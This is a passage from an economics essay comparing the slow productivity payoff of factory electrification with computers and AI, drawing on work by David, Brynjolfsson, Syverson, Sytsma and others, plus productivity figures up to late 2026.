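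Twelve years later, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) had changed their minds. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, they added France and measured how much electricity factories used per worker. Britain, France, Germany and Japan electrified along similar paths, well behind the United States, but their labour productivity followed different paths. Productivity growth accelerated across the interwar period in Britain and Japan, while in France it accelerated in the 1920s and then stalled. German growth was a little higher than before the war, at 2.8% a year against 2.1%, but it varied so much from year to year that the difference was not statistically significant.

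They also disputed David and Wright's claim that British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electricity by the end of the 1930s. For most of the interwar period, the average American factory worker used about three times as much electricity as the average European one. The two claims may conflict less than they seem to, since electricity could have reached nearly all of British industry while each worker still used much less of it. In that case, though, Britain's productivity growth accelerated at a much lower level of electricity use per worker than the American experience would suggest.

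Ristuccia and Solomou next looked at 108 British manufacturing industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in labour productivity was only 0.22, so one accounted for about 5% of the variation in the other. They also estimated the growth that labour and electricity did not explain, which includes the effects of capital and TFP. Its correlation with electricity use was 0.57. Even this higher correlation is weak evidence that electricity raised productivity, because an industry whose sales are growing for any reason will tend to use more electricity and look more productive.

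The low correlation is evidence against the view that electricity raised productivity everywhere, but it has serious limits as a test of David's argument. The five years cover a slump and a recovery, and David expected productivity gains to come well after factories adopted electricity. The electricity figures include power used for furnaces and chemical processes, and do not show which firms had rearranged their factories. The British census had no figures for capital, so Ristuccia and Solomou could not check for the fall in capital per unit of output that David and Wright considered so important. Their comparison between countries is stronger evidence, and makes it hard to argue that a general-purpose technology reliably produces a surge in productivity.

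### Whether computers spread like electricity

According to David, computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. So when Solow made his remark, the computerisation of the economy was roughly as far along as the electrification of factories had been around 1900.

David also compared the speed of the two changes. He estimated that the computers' share grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. The share of factory power provided by what he called secondary motors, which he used as a sign of unit drive, had grown by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914.

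The match is less impressive than it looks, because David's figures for computers stopped at 18.4% in 1992 and he extrapolated the later values. The share grew by about 31% a year over the period with data. The electrical figure is also uncertain, because Ristuccia and Solomou define secondary motors as those running on electricity that the factory generated itself. Under that definition, the figure would not show whether each machine had its own motor.

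The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers were getting cheaper so much faster than electricity ever had that the timetable of electrification was irrelevant. David replied with estimates by another economist, Daniel Sichel, that the real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, and the price of electricity by 7.0% a year between 1899 and 1948. David thought it odd to compare six years with half a century, so he chose an equally early period in the history of electricity, 1892 to 1902. The price fell by only 1.3% a year in that period, which rather supports Triplett. The decline then accelerated to 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year between 1912 and 1920.

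Triplett also thought that Sichel's figures understated the fall in computer prices, since buyers were getting software with the machine. David answered that software was growing so large that it used up much of the extra computing power. His better reply was that prices do not settle the matter, because a firm can buy a cheaper computer quickly but takes much longer to change its routines and the jobs of its staff.

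In a 2005 survey, in a passage that Ristuccia and Solomou quote, Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau wrote that a wider body of data, covering fifteen more years, confirmed David's hypothesis. But they also noted that computers had improved and fallen in price far faster than electricity, yet had spread more slowly, and that the productivity slowdown that accompanied computers was deeper. The slower spread is hard to reconcile with David's matching growth rates, and the price difference supports Triplett's argument. David's reply to Triplett came five years before the survey, so it does not address these findings.

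David and Wright warned in 1999, and again in 2003, that the history of the dynamo could show that disappointment with computers was premature, but not whether or when a surge in productivity would come. They wrote that similar statistics from two periods are usually a coincidence, and that the future of computing depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

### The computer boom and its end

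US labour productivity growth did speed up, from about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s to nearly 3% a year between about 1995 and 2004, and then fell back to roughly the old rate. When David wrote in January 2000, he could see only the beginning of the faster growth, and he noted that many economists thought it might be temporary.

The modest version of David's argument holds up, since anyone who had decided in 1990 that computers would never do much for productivity would have been wrong within a few years. The timing of diffusion adds only weak support. Extending his extrapolation by two years has computers passing the halfway mark in 1999, in the middle of the period of fast productivity growth, but the same growth rate takes their share above 100% by 2004.

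The speed-up was also smaller than the one in the 1920s, but a fair comparison has to use the same part of the economy. In the 1920s, TFP grew by 5% a year in manufacturing but by only about 2% a year in the whole private economy. Computers went largely into offices, shops and banks, where output is harder to measure, so it was never reasonable to expect a surge as large as the one in manufacturing in the 1920s.

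The reorganisation David had in mind is harder to find in the boom. In 2000, he still described it as a prospect, expecting gains from specialised hand-held devices, networks that handled orders and invoices between firms, and working at home, which would save office space. By then, productivity had already been growing faster for several years. Either firms had reorganised sooner than he realised, or much of the early gain did not depend on the kind of change he expected.

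The comparison is weakest for the years after each surge. Manufacturing TFP growth fell after 1929 too, but only to just under 2% a year, still well above its rate before the surge, and David and Wright regarded the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. After 2004, productivity growth returned to about its rate before the boom. The comparison could not be proved wrong if it allowed for any number of pauses of any length, which is a problem with explaining this slowdown as a pause before a second, larger surge. David had also warned against using the dynamo to make that kind of prediction.

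## Whether AI's productivity gains will be delayed in the same way

Economists began applying David's argument to AI during the slowdown that followed the computer boom. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) pointed out that machines were starting to match people at recognising images and speech, yet US labour productivity had grown by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half its rate in the previous decade. Of four possible explanations, they preferred the one that the gains were real but needed time. The other three were that AI might disappoint, that the statistics might miss its benefits, and that a few firms might be capturing the gains and wasting resources in the fight over them.

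Part of the reason is that a technology needs many large uses to make much difference to national productivity figures. By their arithmetic, if self-driving vehicles let 1.5 million drivers do the work of 3.5 million, US labour productivity would rise by 1.7%, or only 0.17 percentage points a year over a decade.

AI also needs complementary investment, meaning spending on redesign, training, software and equipment, before it can raise productivity. Firms that installed large business-planning systems almost always spent several times as much on redesign and training as on the hardware and software. Earlier research by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity benefits of computers kept growing for about seven years after a firm bought them.

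Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on David's work on electrification. They wrote that at least half of American manufacturing establishments had no electricity until 1919, but Devine's figure for that year is the electric share of factory horsepower, which was about half. They also compared labour productivity since 1970 with the years from 1890 to 1940. In both periods, productivity grew slowly for about 25 years and fast for a decade, and then growth slowed again. Growth recovered to 2.7% a year between 1933 and 1940, which they took as a sign that a technology's gains can come in more than one wave.

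This is a weak precedent for AI because the comparison deliberately combines electricity with the internal combustion engine, and the last wave coincided with recovery from the Depression. David and Wright had also warned against this kind of match.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, developed the idea that complementary investment distorts the statistics, first downwards and then upwards.

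Suppose a firm's 100 workers make $10 million of goods a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to reorganise its work around AI, so it makes only $9 million of goods. The reorganisation is an investment, worth $1 million if valued at the output the firm gave up, but standard accounts treat it as an ordinary expense. If the ten workers had built an office instead, statisticians would have counted the building as output.

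The next year, all 100 workers return to production and the new arrangement raises output to $10.5 million. Measured TFP is now 5% above its starting point, which overstates the gain because the firm is also using $1 million of uncounted capital. If capital normally earns 15% a year, $150,000 of the extra output is the return on that capital, and the true TFP gain is about 3.4%.

| | Goods made | Unmeasured investment | Measured TFP | TFP with the investment counted |
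|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | none | 100 | 100 |
| Year of reorganisation | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 | 100 |
| Year after | $10.5 million | none | 105 | 103.4 |

Measured productivity first dips below its true path and then climbs above it, roughly forming a J on a graph. The error disappears once firms invest only enough to maintain what they have built, because the output and inputs missing from the measurements then cancel out. With earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade.

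The J-curve is a sound account of how the statistics can mislead, but it makes the case for delay hard to test. Measured growth would be slow whether firms were building valuable new ways of working or wasting their money. Share prices offer a partial check, since investors should pay more for firms with valuable unmeasured assets. In the computer era, each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $10 of market value. But share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

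### Signs of an early stage

Chad Syverson returned to the question in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Syverson doubts that AI alone started the faster growth, because investment in AI was still small at the time, while business formation and job-changing had jumped as the pandemic eased.

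Syverson also compared sectors and found that those using more AI in 2025 had a larger rise in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, because its contribution rose a lot even though it used little AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits this is "thin statistical ice".

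In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) divided recent labour productivity growth into its components. The largest change was in capital deepening, or more or better equipment for each hour of work. It added about 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the 2010s and 0.9 points between 2023 and mid-2025. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth improved only modestly.

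Sytsma considers this pattern typical of the early years of a general-purpose technology. It is closer to American manufacturing before 1919, when capital per unit of output was rising in most industries, than to manufacturing in the 1920s, though the resemblance is loose. But any investment boom would produce the same pattern, including one that never paid off.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI, which produces text, code and images, is most like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until every workplace had one. The dynamo prompted further inventions, such as new factory layouts, so its effect lasted longer. The microscope made research more productive, which can raise growth for longer still.

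Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. This conclusion mainly concerns how long the productivity gains will last, and they still expect the gains to arrive slowly. Engineers had worked out the fundamentals of modern computing by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came some fifty years later. Their spring 2026 update, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, puts reorganisation first among the obstacles.

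The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more heavily on the history of electrification in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They follow David's account of the factories and expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, however fast the technology improves. The evidence from American counties near hydropower fits this argument poorly, because factories there reorganised and became more productive early.

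### The case for a shorter wait

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will affect national productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, because it improves activities that are already large. An industry adds to national productivity growth roughly in proportion to its size. If software is 4% of GDP and AI raises its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, the economy gains 0.4 points a year. An industry a tenth as large would add 0.04 points. Software already makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engine production took around 100 years to reach.

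Bontadini and colleagues think AI has already begun to raise productivity. They estimate that software and the research behind it accounted for half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024, and for half of its acceleration relative to the previous five years. But their estimate includes all of software's contribution, not just AI's, and most of the period came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is better evidence that software contributes enough to growth for AI to matter quickly than that AI has already raised productivity. They also estimate that AI could in future add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

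Many lower forecasts start from individual tasks. In an example from Bontadini and colleagues, AI can help with 30% of tasks, firms find it profitable to automate a fifth of those, and they save 30% of the cost. Multiplying these gives a total saving of 1.8%, or 0.18 percentage points a year over ten years. The ten-year period is an assumption, so a forecast of this kind cannot show how long the delay will be. If firms made the same changes in three years, the gain would be 0.6 points a year.

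AI also reaches its users more easily than electricity did. Sytsma, who leans towards expecting a delay, acknowledges that firms can use AI through cloud services without building much infrastructure of their own. Many of their workers already have the computers, phones and internet connections they need.

AI is also improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. These are largely software tasks, so the results are weaker evidence of how soon a hospital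 or a building firm will benefit.

Based on this kind of progress, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, November 2026).

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel hosted the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Full automation is a far higher bar than faster productivity growth, so large gains could come well before then. The 18 years from ChatGPT's release to 2040 are also about half the roughly 36 years between factories' first use of electric motors and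 the start of the 1920s productivity surge.

### Replacing equipment and reorganising work

Factories electrified slowly partly because their engines and shafts still worked. A firm that adopts AI can usually keep its computers, so this cause of delay should be much weaker. Old software and scattered records could still delay the gains, however. Baily and colleagues cite research showing that earlier kinds of AI spread mainly among firms that needed less complementary innovation, such as those that had been highly digital since their founding. New cotton mills were also much quicker to electrify than old ones. If established firms now gain from AI about as soon as new firms in the same industry, old equipment and systems are not the main obstacle.

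The suppliers of AI do have to build a great deal. Sytsma cites a forecast that data centres will more than double their electricity use by 2030, and warns that slow construction of power plants and grids could hold AI back, much as some factories had to wait for a utility to reach them. The hydropower evidence suggests that cheap electricity mattered more than reorganisation, which points to a short delay for AI as long as computing capacity keeps up with demand. Rising prices or rationing of AI services would be a sign that it was not keeping up.

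How much firms must reorganise is less clear. Some gains need very little change. In a customer service study that Sytsma describes, workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, and novices and less skilled workers resolved 34% more. But speeding up one stage of work may not raise a firm's output much if the next stage stays slow, just as replacing a steam engine with one large motor left the rest of the factory unchanged.

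A good test would follow firms before and after they adopted AI, as Damron did with cotton mills, and record which ones changed their workflows and jobs. The North Carolina reports lacked that information, but researchers can still collect it for AI.

### Whether AI can do part of the work itself

AI can help firms adopt it, whereas managers and engineers had to redesign factories for electric motors themselves. AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's systems, and it can help plan new procedures and train staff. Baily and colleagues describe coding agents that read and change a programmer's files by themselves, where earlier tools only suggested individual lines.

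Unlike electricity, AI can supply some of the complementary investment it needs. This is an important difference, but regulators still have to approve some uses, and managers have to decide who will lose authority or a job. If AI is supplying much of what it needs, firms should spend less on redesign and training for each dollar they spend on AI, and the lag should be shorter than the seven years of the computer era.

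AI may also speed up invention. Bontadini and colleagues use a classification in which electricity is a general-purpose technology but not an "invention in the method of inventing", while deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, is both. If that is right, electrification may still show how slowly firms change, but it is a poor guide to how large AI's gains could become.

So far, much of the evidence on AI and invention measures how much AI is used. Baily and colleagues report that scientists' share of requests to Anthropic's Claude was about seven times their share of employment, but that tasks directly related to scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of requests. Early versions of their paper also cited a study that reported much faster discovery of new materials with AI. Baily and colleagues stopped relying on that study after its author's institution and prominent researchers questioned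 whether it was genuine.

Mathematics now provides stronger evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about the limits of efficient computation, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. But a proof only has to be checked, while a new drug needs trials and a new alloy needs a factory. For AI's effect on research to show up in productivity, AI would have to produce more usable inventions per dollar of research, and TFP growth would then have to rise in the industries that use them.

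### Use, profits and productivity in late 2026

Surveys give widely different estimates of how many businesses use AI. Baily and colleagues report that 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026 according to the Census Bureau, compared with 88% in a late 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of mostly smaller firms, while large corporations dominate McKinsey's sample. *Fortune* reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the Census figure had reached a quarter by December 2026, and was more than 60% for computing and publishing firms.

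Electricity provided a quarter of factory horsepower in 1909, 26 years after the first factory motors. AI reached a quarter of businesses about four years after ChatGPT's release. This comparison exaggerates the difference in speed, because a business counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work. The polling company Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

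AI is being used more widely, but in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was still flat at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, though, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers.

Labour productivity in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). In manufacturing, where electricity had its largest measured effect, the rate was only 0.3%. The overall figure may rise, because the government has since raised its estimate of economic growth for the quarter to 4.3% (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

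Quarterly productivity figures fluctuate, so growth over a full year is a better guide. That growth was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is almost the same as the average since mid-2022 and well below the rate of nearly 3% during the computer boom. Productivity growth has therefore not clearly risen further as AI has spread.

This fits the case for delay, but the delay could still be short, because models that can complete a day's work are very new. Several more years of productivity growth near 2%, with AI in heavy daily use, would be strong evidence against a short delay. Sustained growth above 3%, led by the industries that use AI most, would be evidence against a long one.

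### How the factory history reaches writers on AI

Many people know the factory history from popular versions such as Tim Harford's BBC article, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Its outline matches Devine's account, including the move from one engine to motors that each drove a small group of machines, and then to a separate motor for each machine. Harford also mentions cheaper mains electricity and the limits on immigration.

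Harford's article makes the change sound more complete than it was. He writes that "you needed to change everything", but the mill in Columbia, South Carolina, ran successfully with only group drive. He says that workers set the pace in the new factories, which describes a machinist with an adjustable lathe better than a worker on Ford's assembly line. The article also leaves out technical obstacles, such as machine tools built for belts, so the delay looks more like a failure of imagination than it was.

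Harford credits David and does not mention Devine or the book, although details such as the thousands of drip oilers also appear in Devine's work. Economists writing about AI usually do the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Syverson and Sytsma all cite David but not Devine or *Electricity in the American Economy*. Baily and colleagues and Bontadini and colleagues also credit David when they discuss electricity.

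The book therefore seems to have influenced the AI debate indirectly, through the research by Devine that David had already used. Its other main claim, that electrification saved energy for the country as a whole, did not become part of that debate.
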